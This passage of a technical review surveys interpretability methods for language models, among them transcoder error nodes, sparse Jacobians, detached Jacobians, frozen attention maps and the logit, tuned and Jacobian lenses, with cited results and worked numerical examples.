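A local replacement matches the original model no matter how bad the transcoder is, because the error nodes supply whatever is missing. Researchers use two scores to measure how much the graph relies on these nodes. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that does not come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the initial vectors. If errors supply 10% of the input at each of five successive steps, completeness is 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

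In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, switching from separate transcoders to a cross-layer one raised the replacement score from 0.37 to 0.61, while completeness rose only from 0.78 to 0.80. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open training library, reports about 0.8 and 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with 70% to 80% of the variance explained.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) shows that error nodes can easily hide a change in the model. It edited one fact in a model's weights and kept the old cross-layer transcoder. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3, but completeness fell by only about 0.06. Neither changed much on prompts about related, unedited facts. Training the transcoder further on general text did not restore the replacement score. Someone who checked only completeness could easily miss that the transcoder no longer described how the model recalled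 the edited fact.

Error nodes can also dominate a graph. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace the source of the refusal. Earlier circuits built from sparse autoencoders had the same weakness. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the circuits researchers interpreted had a faithfulness score of only 0.21, and that removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model.

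### Whether the replacement takes the same steps

Even a replacement with no error could compute the right output differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing features in the original model and in the local replacement, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew much larger over further layers. A graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of removing the first feature. The graphs are therefore useful for suggesting mechanisms, but each mechanism still needs to be tested in the original model.

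Cross-layer transcoders are especially prone to shortening computations. Suppose layer 1 computes B from A, and layer 2 computes C from B. A single feature that detects A can write B into the first layer's output and C into the second's, so C no longer depends on B. The sparsity penalty favors this because it uses the length of all of a feature's output vectors joined together. Two output vectors of length 1 have a joint length of 1.41, while two separate features of the same strength have a total length of 2. In an analogy about capitals, Ameisen and colleagues found that the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. They acknowledge that the shorter graphs can hide real steps, such as features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforce each other over several layers.

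Testing features one at a time does not easily resolve this. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that removing a single cross-layer feature usually had no effect, which it attributes to redundancy. A feature can therefore have a clear place in the graph even if removing it alone makes no measurable difference.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) raise a more basic doubt in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. In 13 open transcoders, each trained on a single layer, they found many features that closely matched one neuron of the original block in both input and output. These "neuron features" made up about half of the active features in late layers.

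They also compared the transcoder's Jacobian with that of the real block, treating each matrix as one long vector. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity was only about 0.3. The neuron features alone gave the same similarity, while all the other features together gave about 0.05. When they retrained a transcoder from a different random seed, most of the features that reappeared were neuron features. There is little evidence that the block computes its output through the other features, though they may still detect real patterns in text. In a test on specific two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and the best neuron almost never did.

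Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore propose using the most active neurons directly. With one extra linear map on their output, these neurons preserved the model's output distribution better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the block's output less accurately. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the extra map was trained partly to preserve the output distribution, whereas transcoders are normally trained only to reconstruct the block's output.

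### Sparse Jacobians

Another approach keeps the original block and looks for features that make it simple. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train one autoencoder on a feed-forward block's input and another on its output. Decoding the input features, running the real block and encoding the result gives a function from input features to output features. Its Jacobian contains one weight for each pair: how much the output feature changes when the input feature changes slightly. The training loss is

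input error + output error + (λ/k²) × (sum of the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries)

where k is the number of features that each autoencoder keeps active. The last term favours features for which each output depends on only a few inputs.

With 32,000 features on each side, the full Jacobian would have about a billion entries per token. Only the active features matter, so with k = 32, 1,024 entries remain. Training the pair took about twice as long as training one ordinary autoencoder. In Pythia models, the method produced much sparser Jacobians with only a slight loss in reconstruction, provided λ was not too large. The Jacobians were also sparser in trained models than in models with random weights, which suggests that the sparsity is partly learned.

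A Jacobian describes small changes, so Farnik and colleagues also tested how well it predicts the effect of a large one. They reduced an input feature by 1, when the median strength was 2.5, and the Jacobian predicted the size of the change in the output feature almost exactly for 97.7% of input-output pairs. This is encouraging, but the method makes most of the Jacobian's entries close to zero, so many of the correct predictions may be for pairs where the output barely changes. The experiments covered single feed-forward blocks of an older design.

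*SCALAR* (2025) extends the calculation to a block together with the residual stream, in small language models. The weight between two features is then the sum of a part from the stream, which carries features forward, and a part from the block, which builds them anew. Suppose the earlier feature writes along (0.6, 0.8) and the later one reads along (1, 0). The stream contributes 0.6. If the block responds to a small increase in the earlier feature by adding (−0.5, 0.3) per unit, it contributes −0.5. The total weight is 0.1, so the block nearly cancels the stream's contribution.

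All these weights assume that the set of active features stays the same. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested this on five public pairs of autoencoders for neighbouring layers of Pythia models. These autoencoders keep only the k highest-scoring features. Removing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted on average for 73% to 84% of the squared change.

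For example, if an autoencoder keeps the top two of the scores 3.0, 2.1 and 2.0, raising the last score by 0.2 turns the third feature on at 2.2 and drops the second from 2.1 to 0. Li's correction adds the predicted changes to all the scores and then selects the top k again. On one pair, this reduced the median relative error in the predicted feature strengths from 0.739 to 0.121.

But the more accurate feature strengths predicted the model's behaviour less well. Li decoded both sets of predictions into hidden states and measured how the model's preference between singular and plural verbs changed. The uncorrected predictions came closer to the true effect, because the features that switched on or off produced a larger change in the hidden state than the model did. On this task, at least, much of the apparent building and removal of features came from the autoencoder's cutoff rather than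 from the model.

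## Exact linear maps for a single input

An attribution graph is exact for one prompt partly because it holds the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt. Holding these values fixed also gives linear maps without any fitting. Many parts of a transformer have the form A(x)·x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input x. RMSNorm, for instance, rescales a vector by a number computed from that vector. If we compute A(x) for one input and hold it fixed, the resulting map is linear and gives exactly the model's output for that input.

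### An attention head as two matrices

An attention head is the simplest case. The model stores the matrix that a head applies to hidden states as two smaller ones, a value matrix W_V and an output matrix W_O. Elhage and colleagues multiply them together, so that the head's output at position i is

Σ a(i, j) · W_O W_V · h(j)

where a(i, j) is the weight that position i gives to position j. The product W_O W_V, called the output-value or OV circuit, determines what the head moves. The weights come from a different product, the query-key or QK circuit. Up to a constant, the score that position i gives to position j before the softmax is h(i)ᵀ · W_Qᵀ W_K · h(j).

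Suppose W_O W_V sends (x, y) to (y/2, 2x), and the head gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12 to the states (3, 1) and (1, 1). Its output is 0.88·(0.5, 6) + 0.12·(0.5, 2) = (0.5, 5.52).

Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model twice, recording the attention weights in the first run and reusing them in the second. Their small models have no feed-forward blocks, so if normalisation is ignored, the token scores in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

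The separation between the two circuits also explains some errors. In a one-layer model, a head can attend from "in" or "at" back to "keep" and raise the score of "mind" or "bay". But the OV circuit receives only the state at "keep", so a head that promotes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

Multiplying the OV circuit by the model's embedding and unembedding matrices gives a table of how attending to each token changes the score of every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the table has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarise it with its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue roughly means that a group of tokens raises its own scores, which suggests copying. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mostly copy. This is strong evidence but not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues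 can still lower some tokens' own scores.

### Reading a head's singular directions

Singular directions give a shorter description of a linear map. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) explains these directions for the OV circuit of an attention head in CLIP, a model that relates images to text. The head reads each input direction from the residual stream and writes the paired output direction in response.

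In the QK circuit, one direction of each pair applies to the attending position and the other to the position it may attend to. The pair adds to the attention score the product of its stretch and the two directions' inner products with the representations at those positions. With a stretch of 2 and inner products of 3 and 0.5, it adds 3. If either inner product is zero, it adds nothing, which is why *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) compares the pair to a key and a lock.

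Researchers often label OV directions by multiplying them by the unembedding and listing the highest-scoring tokens. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) does this for heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. *Traveling Words* (2023) notes that reversing both directions of a pair leaves the map unchanged, so both ends of a direction need a label. It finds readable patterns in nine of the twelve heads in GPT-2's last layer, including one for jobs and industries and one for gendered words. It finds only one readable head in layer 5 and none in layer 0. The unembedding normally applies only to the last hidden state and may be the wrong way to read early heads, so those heads may still do something simple.

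A singular direction can also mix several features, because singular directions are perpendicular to each other and feature directions usually are not. Singular directions are even less useful for a head that rotates states along a curve, because a pure rotation scales all directions equally and so has no unique singular directions.

### Singular directions in three tasks

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, tested how many singular directions GPT-2 small needs for three tasks. The model had to name the recipient of an object, continue a text with a number larger than an earlier one, or choose "he" or "she" to match a name. They proceeded in four steps:

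1. Append a constant 1 to each input, so that any added vector becomes part of the matrix.
2. Compute the singular directions of every QK and OV circuit and of both matrices in every feed-forward block.
3. Give each direction an adjustable mask between 0 and 1.
4. Train the masks to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model plus a penalty on the sum of the masks.

| Task | Directions kept | Divergence | Accuracy: original / masked | Exact match |
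|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.79 / 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Larger number | 4.8% | 0.23 | not given | 0.33 |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.86 |

Exact match is the share of prompts on which the masked model gives the original model's answer. The masked model does well on the pronoun task but usually gives a different answer from the original on the number task. Ahmad and colleagues call the impact there minimal, which seems too generous, although many numbers can be correct.

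Outside the QK circuits, a mask of 0 replaces a direction's value with its value from an altered prompt that calls for a different answer, rather than deleting the direction. The small percentages therefore show that few directions carry the difference between the two prompts. The model may still need the other directions for everything the prompts have in common.

The chosen directions preserved the output much better than those with the largest stretches did. This makes sense because the stretch measures how much a head would scale input along a direction, not how much input a task supplies along it.

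Ahmad and colleagues then examined head 9.6, which earlier work had identified as important for naming the recipient. One direction responded 20 to 25 times more strongly to the first token than to later ones. Another separated names (average 3.52) from action words such as "went" and "gave" (−4.44). A third responded to names, often more strongly at their first mention, with 5.22 for the first "Kevin" in one prompt and 2.07 for the second. These interpretations come from prompts with very uniform wording, so a direction that separates names from verbs there might respond to capital letters in ordinary text.

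The pronoun task provides the best causal evidence. Certain fixed directions push the output towards "he" or "she", with a strength that depends on the context. Changing that strength flipped the model's choice every time. This shows that the directions can control the choice of pronoun, but not that the model depends on them, since other components might supply the same information. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully establish each direction's causal role. They also tested only one small model.

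### The detached Jacobian

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, extended the freezing of attention weights to whole modern models. Three kinds of operation need a frozen part:

- **Normalisation.** Golden keeps RMSNorm's divisor at its value for the chosen input.
- **Activation functions.** The function SiLU, also called Swish, is x·sigmoid(x), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Golden freezes the sigmoid and leaves the x in front of it variable. Many models use a gated block that computes SiLU(Wx) and multiplies it, entry by entry, by Zx, where W and Z are matrices. Here Golden freezes all of SiLU(Wx).
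- **Attention.** Golden freezes the softmax weights, leaving the OV circuit as a linear map.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a similar rule for any smooth activation function that maps zero to zero. The output of such a function equals its input times a ratio that depends on the input, so holding the ratio fixed makes the function linear.

Golden applies these rules with "detach", a standard software operation that treats a number as constant when computing derivatives. It does not change the model's output, but it changes the Jacobian. The result, the detached Jacobian, is one matrix J_i for each input token, and the final hidden state y is

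y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + J_k x_k

where x₀ to x_k are the tokens' initial vectors. For Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix has 3,072 rows and columns. Every matrix depends on the whole text, so a new text requires new matrices. Computing them took about 10 seconds for eight tokens. The equation has no constant term because the models' linear layers add no fixed vectors.

In double precision, the relative error was below 10⁻¹³, close to rounding error. Golden demonstrated this for Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and gave further examples from the Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2 families. An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, also included a compressed Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and reported errors of about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 10⁻³ in half precision.

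### What the leading directions decode to

Golden computed the singular directions of each token's matrix, compared the input directions with the model's input embeddings, and decoded the output directions through the unembedding. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The leading output directions decoded to candidates such as "most" and "first", while the input directions matched "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with some unrelated tokens.

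The same method works for the map from the input to any middle layer. In Qwen 3 14B, directions in the early layers were unintelligible. From about layer 25 they decoded to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit", and later to the predicted token, "only". Some decoded tokens had no obvious connection to the prompt, including "Saddam" and "Mosul".

Golden also compared Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 4B on 100 short phrases. For 21 phrases, the leading direction in both models decoded to common continuations, such as "the" and "what" after "To see". For 38 phrases, some of Qwen's weaker directions decoded to related tokens in other languages, such as the Chinese words for "vase" and "window" after "The broken". For 33 phrases, some decoded to word fragments. Decoding random directions would show how much of this occurs because Qwen's vocabulary contains many Chinese tokens and fragments. The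 vocabulary probably doesn't explain why the Chinese words fit the phrases in meaning.

Golden concludes that the models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces. The evidence is the stable rank, the sum of the squared stretches divided by the largest squared stretch. The stable rank of the first token's matrix averaged 1.01 in Qwen and 1.06 in Llama, so one pair of directions accounts for nearly all the stretching.

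But a pair with a large stretch can contribute little to the actual output. Suppose a matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 1. Its stable rank is 1.01. Applied to (0.01, 1), it gives (0.1, 1), so the weaker pair produces almost the whole output. To measure each pair's contribution to a given output, we have to multiply its stretch by the inner product of its input direction with the actual token vector. Even if the map for each text really is low-dimensional, different texts may use different directions.

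### What exactness shows

For a single SiLU function, the frozen map reproduces the output at the chosen input but not the slope there. At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.881, so the frozen map multiplies its input by 0.881 and gives the correct output, 1.762. The derivative there is 1.091 because it also includes the change in the sigmoid, so the tangent line is 1.091x − 0.420.

| Input | True output | Frozen map | Tangent |
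|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.762 | 1.762 |
| 3 | 2.858 | 2.642 | 2.852 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.420 |
| −2 | −0.238 | −1.762 | −2.602 |

The frozen map and the tangent are both exact at x = 2, but at x = 3 the frozen map is off by 0.215 and the tangent by only 0.005. The nonlinearity remains in the factor A(x), which is 0.881 at 2 and 0.953 at 3. Golden calls the models "pointwise" rather than piecewise linear and warns that the matrices change greatly even a short distance from the input.

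The table also helps explain why Golden found that multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input did not reproduce the model's output. The ordinary derivative gives the slope of a tangent, which also needs a constant term. At x = 2, the derivative times the input is 2.182, and subtracting 0.420 gives the correct output. Golden treats the mismatch as a reason to detach, but the ordinary Jacobian would also be exact at the chosen input if its constant term were included.

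Reproducing a single output exactly with a linear map is no evidence about a model's mechanism. For any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/(x·x) takes x to y. If x is (3, 1) and y is (1, 2), the matrix has rows (0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.2). This matrix has rank one, and constructing it requires no knowledge of how the model works. The tiny error in Golden's experiments confirms the algebra and the code, but it would be just as small for a model with no interpretable structure.

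*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* raises a related objection to claims about the architecture's linearity. A hidden state is exactly the sum of all earlier contributions, but adding a vector at one layer changes the contributions of every later layer, so the sum from the original run does not predict the new state. The running sum also does not distinguish transformers from other layered networks, because any layered network's state is trivially a weighted sum of its layer outputs, with a weight of 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest.

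### Several exact accounts of one output

A defender of the detached Jacobian could argue that it doesn't need to predict the model's outputs for other inputs. Unlike the arbitrary rank-one matrix, it is built from the model's weights and the values the model computed for this text, so it can show which tokens and directions produced this output.

I think this reply is right, but the items depend on what we freeze. If Wx is 2 and Zx is 3 for one neuron in a gated block, the output is SiLU(2) × 3, or 5.285. Golden freezes SiLU(Wx) at 1.762 and credits the whole output to the direction that Z reads. Freezing the sigmoid and Zx instead gives 2.642 × Wx, which is equally exact but credits everything to the direction that W reads. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) splits the credit equally. All three add up to 5.285, but they give different singular directions.

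Attention weights can similarly be frozen or differentiated. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) froze attention weights and LayerNorm with the same detach operation that Golden used three years later. They note that the query position then gets no credit for its effect on the attention weights. The ordinary derivative includes this effect. *MSign* (2026) shows that the softmax responds only weakly to its scores when attention is sharply peaked. For two positions with equal weights, the derivative of either weight with respect to its own score is 0.25. With weights of 0.98 and 0.02, it is about 0.02. The frozen and ordinary derivatives are therefore more likely to agree for heads that attend almost entirely to one token.

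They differ most clearly on normalisation. Making a vector longer doesn't change its normalised form, so multiplying the ordinary derivative of RMSNorm by the input gives zero. Ali and colleagues proved nearly the same for LayerNorm. If we credit each input with its value times its derivative, the credits sum to almost zero whenever LayerNorm's small stabilising constant is negligible. Holding the divisor fixed restores the total.

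### Evidence from interventions

Interventions can show whether the frozen account is useful as well as exact. Golden's own test used the matrices to steer text. The new hidden state at a middle layer was

λ·(state for the new text) + (1 − λ)·J·(initial vectors of the new text)

where J came from the phrase "The Golden Gate" and λ set the balance. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Golden concludes that the matrices capture real semantic representations.

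Golden gives only three such examples, each from a different model, and does not compare the method with adding a fixed vector. If one pair of directions dominates J, the output of J points in roughly the same direction, or the opposite one, whatever the new text is, so the operator may act much like an added vector.

Much better evidence comes from activation patching, in which researchers replace one component's output with its value from another prompt and measure the change in the answer. Doing this for every component is slow, so they often estimate the effect by multiplying the change in the component's output by a derivative. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that estimates using the ordinary derivative explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects. In one case, the response flattened out between the two prompts, so the derivative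 at the starting point overstated the effect.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replaced the ordinary derivative with one that treats attention weights, normalisation factors and activation ratios as constants. They tested it on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model had to name the recipient, with the two people's roles swapped within each pair. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between estimated and measured effects rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The modified derivative also did better across the other seven models, which had up to 7 billion parameters. The gains were largest for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream.

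The tangent was more accurate at 3 in the SiLU example, but it is reliable only for small changes, and patching often makes large ones. The frozen gain of 0.881 is the average slope of SiLU between 0 and 2, so the frozen map, unlike the tangent, is exact when the input drops to zero. Something similar may happen in the full model, although patching rarely sets a state to zero and errors can build up or cancel over many layers.

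These results make frozen derivatives a useful tool for finding the components that affect an answer. They support Golden's singular directions only indirectly, because the experiment tested whole components, not the individual directions that Golden decodes. A direct test would remove a decoded direction from the model and check whether the answer changes by the predicted amount. The experiment also covered only one task with formulaic sentences, and a high correlation does not guarantee that the estimated effects are the right size. Averaging ordinary Jacobians over many texts instead produces a single map that is not exact on each text but that researchers can test on new ones.

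## Maps from a middle layer to the output

An averaged Jacobian can stand in for all the layers after a given one. It takes a hidden state from the middle of the network to an estimate of the last hidden state, and the model's own normalisation and unembedding turn that estimate into a score for every token. Researchers call such a map a lens, because the highest-scoring tokens give a rough description of the state in words. There are several ways to build one, but all the lenses for ordinary transformers below have the form

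lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Ah + b))

where W is the unembedding matrix. They differ in how they choose the matrix A and the vector b for each layer.

### The logit lens, linear shortcuts and the tuned lens

The simplest choice is to set A to the identity and b to zero, which applies the unembedding directly to the middle state. The blogger nostalgebraist proposed this method, called the logit lens, in 2020, and it showed that predictions take shape gradually over the layers. It assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one. This is roughly true near the output, where few updates remain, but often false earlier. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which answering "red" requires the intermediate step "Mars". The logit lens shows "Mars" and then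 "red" in the upper layers. Below 58% of the model's depth, it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

*Jump to Conclusions* (Din and colleagues, 2023) fitted A by linear regression instead, minimising the squared distance between Ah and the last hidden state. In GPT-2 and BERT, these linear shortcuts predicted the output from middle layers more accurately than the identity map did. But like other least-squares maps, they can rely on correlations that the later layers do not use, and the fit gives every direction equal weight.

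The tuned lens (Belrose et al., 2023) addresses the second problem by training A and b to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final one. It therefore predicts the model's output better than the other lenses at every depth. On the Mars prompt, however, it gives "red" from 38% of the depth onwards and pushes "Mars" down the list. Gurnee and colleagues also found that in the first third of the model its matrix is practically the identity, and nearly all its advantage over the logit lens comes from b. Since b is the same for every input, the improvement there gives no information about the particular hidden state.

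### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues proposed a lens that measures effects instead of fitting predictions. They set b to zero and A to the average Jacobian:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Here h(l, t) is the hidden state at layer l and position t. The average runs over a thousand texts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. They compute it in four steps:

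1. Run the model on a text of 128 tokens and record the hidden states.
2. Take one coordinate of the last hidden state, add it up over all positions, and compute the derivative of this sum with respect to the state at each position of layer l.
3. Average these derivatives over the positions of layer l. This gives one row of the matrix, and repeating steps 2 and 3 for every coordinate gives the rest.
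4. Average the matrices over all the texts.

Step 2 sums over later positions, while the formula averages over them. If all texts have the same length and all pairs of positions count equally, using the sum changes only the scale of the matrix, which the normalisation removes. For Sonnet 4.5, the target is the state before the last layer, because including that layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

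These are ordinary derivatives, so they include how a change affects the attention weights, unlike the frozen-gate maps for single inputs. Freezing the attention weights made little difference to the readouts and somewhat strengthened the causal effects. The average covers all kinds of text, whereas Hernandez and colleagues had earlier averaged Jacobians for one relation at a time.

For example, suppose hidden states have two numbers, and the unembedding uses the first as the score for "cat" and the second as the score for "dog". Suppose also that J has the rows (0, 1) and (2, 0). The logit lens scores the state (3, 1) as 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". The Jacobian lens first multiplies the state by J, which gives (1, 6), so "dog" scores higher. In this layer, the first coordinate usually leads the model to say "dog", now or later.

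The Jacobian lens multiplies the whole state by J and leaves out the constant term, so it is not a tangent approximation to the output. Through most of the network, it predicts the next token worse than even the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a strength because they want to see the steps that lead to the answer. They tested all three lenses on six kinds of prompts with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered this concept most reliably on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and word associations, and larger for arithmetic, translation, rhymes and spelling mistakes. It beat the other two lenses even when J was averaged over only ten texts.

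### Token directions and the J-space

Each row of the matrix WJ is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token. Apart from normalisation, a token's score is the inner product of its direction with the hidden state. In the example above, the direction for "cat" is (0, 1) and the direction for "dog" is (2, 0).

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the token directions normally span the whole stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of sparse sums of token directions, with at most k directions and non-negative weights, where k is usually no more than 25. A search procedure approximates the closest such sum to a given hidden state. For example, if the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and k is 1, the closest vector to the state (3, 1) is (3, 0), and the remainder is (0, 1).

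In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, about 25 token directions fit a typical hidden state better than random directions would. They account for at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explain, so most of a hidden state is outside the J-space.

The lens can only show tokens in the vocabulary, so "blackmail" appears only as the fragment "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words. A list of tokens also doesn't show how the concepts relate to each other, and some readouts make no sense to the researchers.

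Token directions can be combined into directions for broader concepts. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average direction of words for certainty from the average direction of words for doubt, separately for four kinds of uncertainty. Pushing hidden states along the resulting directions made models hesitate even on simple questions. The paper's confidence score outperformed established methods on four benchmarks. However, the score multiplies a measure based on these directions by the entropy of the model's predictions, so the benchmark results do not test the directions alone.

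### Swapping one concept for another

The swap test exchanges two tokens' coordinates in a hidden state. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the directions of the two tokens, and let c be the two weights for which Vc is closest to the state h. The new state is

h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

where c′ contains the same weights in reverse order. If the two directions are the first two axes of a three-dimensional space, (3, 1, 5) becomes (1, 3, 5). The part of the state that is perpendicular to both directions does not change.

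Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" and "ant" changes the answer to "6". Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 two-step questions with random replacements of the same kind. The answer changed as predicted in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

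Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that later layers use the concept to work out the answer. It is evidence against another explanation, that the direction for "spider" might already contain some of the direction for "8", in which case the swap would simply insert a new answer.

A second pair of experiments tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the state. For each concept, Gurnee and colleagues computed a vector without using the lens, by averaging states that involve the concept and subtracting a baseline. They split this vector into its J-space part and the remainder, then made swaps with each part. In one experiment, the model had to name something it had picked, such as a sport, and a swap succeeded if the new item reached the top five predictions. In the other,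 a swap succeeded if it changed the answer to a two-step question.

| What they swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Token directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part held only about 6% to 7% of the vector's variance in the first experiment and 10% to 15% in the second. The lens selects directions that make the model say particular words, so the naming result partly follows from how the directions were chosen. The result on two-step questions is stronger evidence because the answer is a different word from the swapped concept.

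The same swap can also change the answers to several questions. After a swap of "France" and "China", the model gave the capital, language and continent of China. But across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the right new answer. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, whose directions were already only weakly present before the swap. The model may store small numbers in another form.

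Some tasks do not depend on the token direction even when it is present. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one while the model answered questions about a Spanish passage. The model then named French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in both cases, so a concept's presence in the readout is not evidence that the model needs it for the task.

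### Removing the J-space

Steering with a direction can change a model's output even if the model does not rely on that direction, so deleting it is a useful second test. On two-step questions, deleting the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output distribution about twice as much as deleting the logit lens's or tuned lens's direction.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active token directions at every position over a range of layers. They kept the directions for the ten tokens the intact model was most likely to output next, so that the test would not simply delete the answer. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage barely changed. Summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets were worse than those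 of the intact Haiku 4.5.

Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. This fits the idea that the J-space holds intermediate results, since a model that writes them down no longer needs to store them internally. But it is hard to predict which tasks need the J-space. Performance also fell on trivia questions answered from memory, although the paper lists one-step recall among the things the model can do without the J-space.

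Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" in one neuroscientific theory of conscious access, but Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) states that the results do not show whether Claude is conscious.

### The layers where the lens works

The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of Sonnet 4.5. From about 38% of the depth, the lens gives a few tokens much higher scores than the rest, and the same tokens rank near the top at neighbouring positions. From about 92%, the readouts mainly show the next token. For the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the results of the three steps appear in order in Opus 4.5. 21 reaches the top at about 71% of the depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers.

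The noise in the early layers could mean that they contain no such concepts or that the lens cannot read them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a test that does not use the lens. They replaced a country's initial vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about 38% of the depth, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. Something in the model changes at this depth, but early layers could still contain concepts in a form that the lens misses.

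### What averaging removes

The average of many Jacobians can be quite different from each of them. Suppose a layer's Jacobian has rows (1, 0) and (0, 2) in half of all texts, and (1, 0) and (0, −2) in the other half. The average has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). The second coordinate has twice the effect of the first in every text, but the lens gives it no effect because the sign of that effect depends on the context.

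*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) measured such cancellation in Ouro-2.6B, which runs through the same 48 layers four times. On a scale where the identity matrix has size 1, the average Jacobian across a single layer had a size of 1.24, close to the 1.3 to 1.5 for single prompts. Across more than 48 layers, the average Jacobian's size fell to between 0.13 and 0.3, because the Jacobians for different prompts no longer agreed.

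Cancellation can leave the useful part of a map intact. In Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary 64-layer transformer, the top token of a lens spanning 39 layers matched the model's final prediction only 2% of the time. But for the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", "Italy" was among the lens's top tokens. A few directions seem to have similar effects in most contexts, so averaging does not cancel those effects.

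### The least-squares explanation

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, argue that the averaged Jacobian approximates a linear regression. Let f(h) be the average last hidden state, over the current and later positions, that follows from a middle state h. The best affine prediction of f(h) by least squares has the matrix

A* = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

where Cov(h) is the covariance matrix of the middle states. Stein's lemma, a theorem in statistics, says that the average Jacobian of f equals A* if h has a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional bell curve.

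The function f(x) = x³ illustrates this in one dimension. If x has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative is the average of 3x², which is 3. The least-squares slope is the average of x⁴, which is also 3. But if x is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average derivative is still 3 and the least-squares slope is 1, because the line y = x passes through both points.

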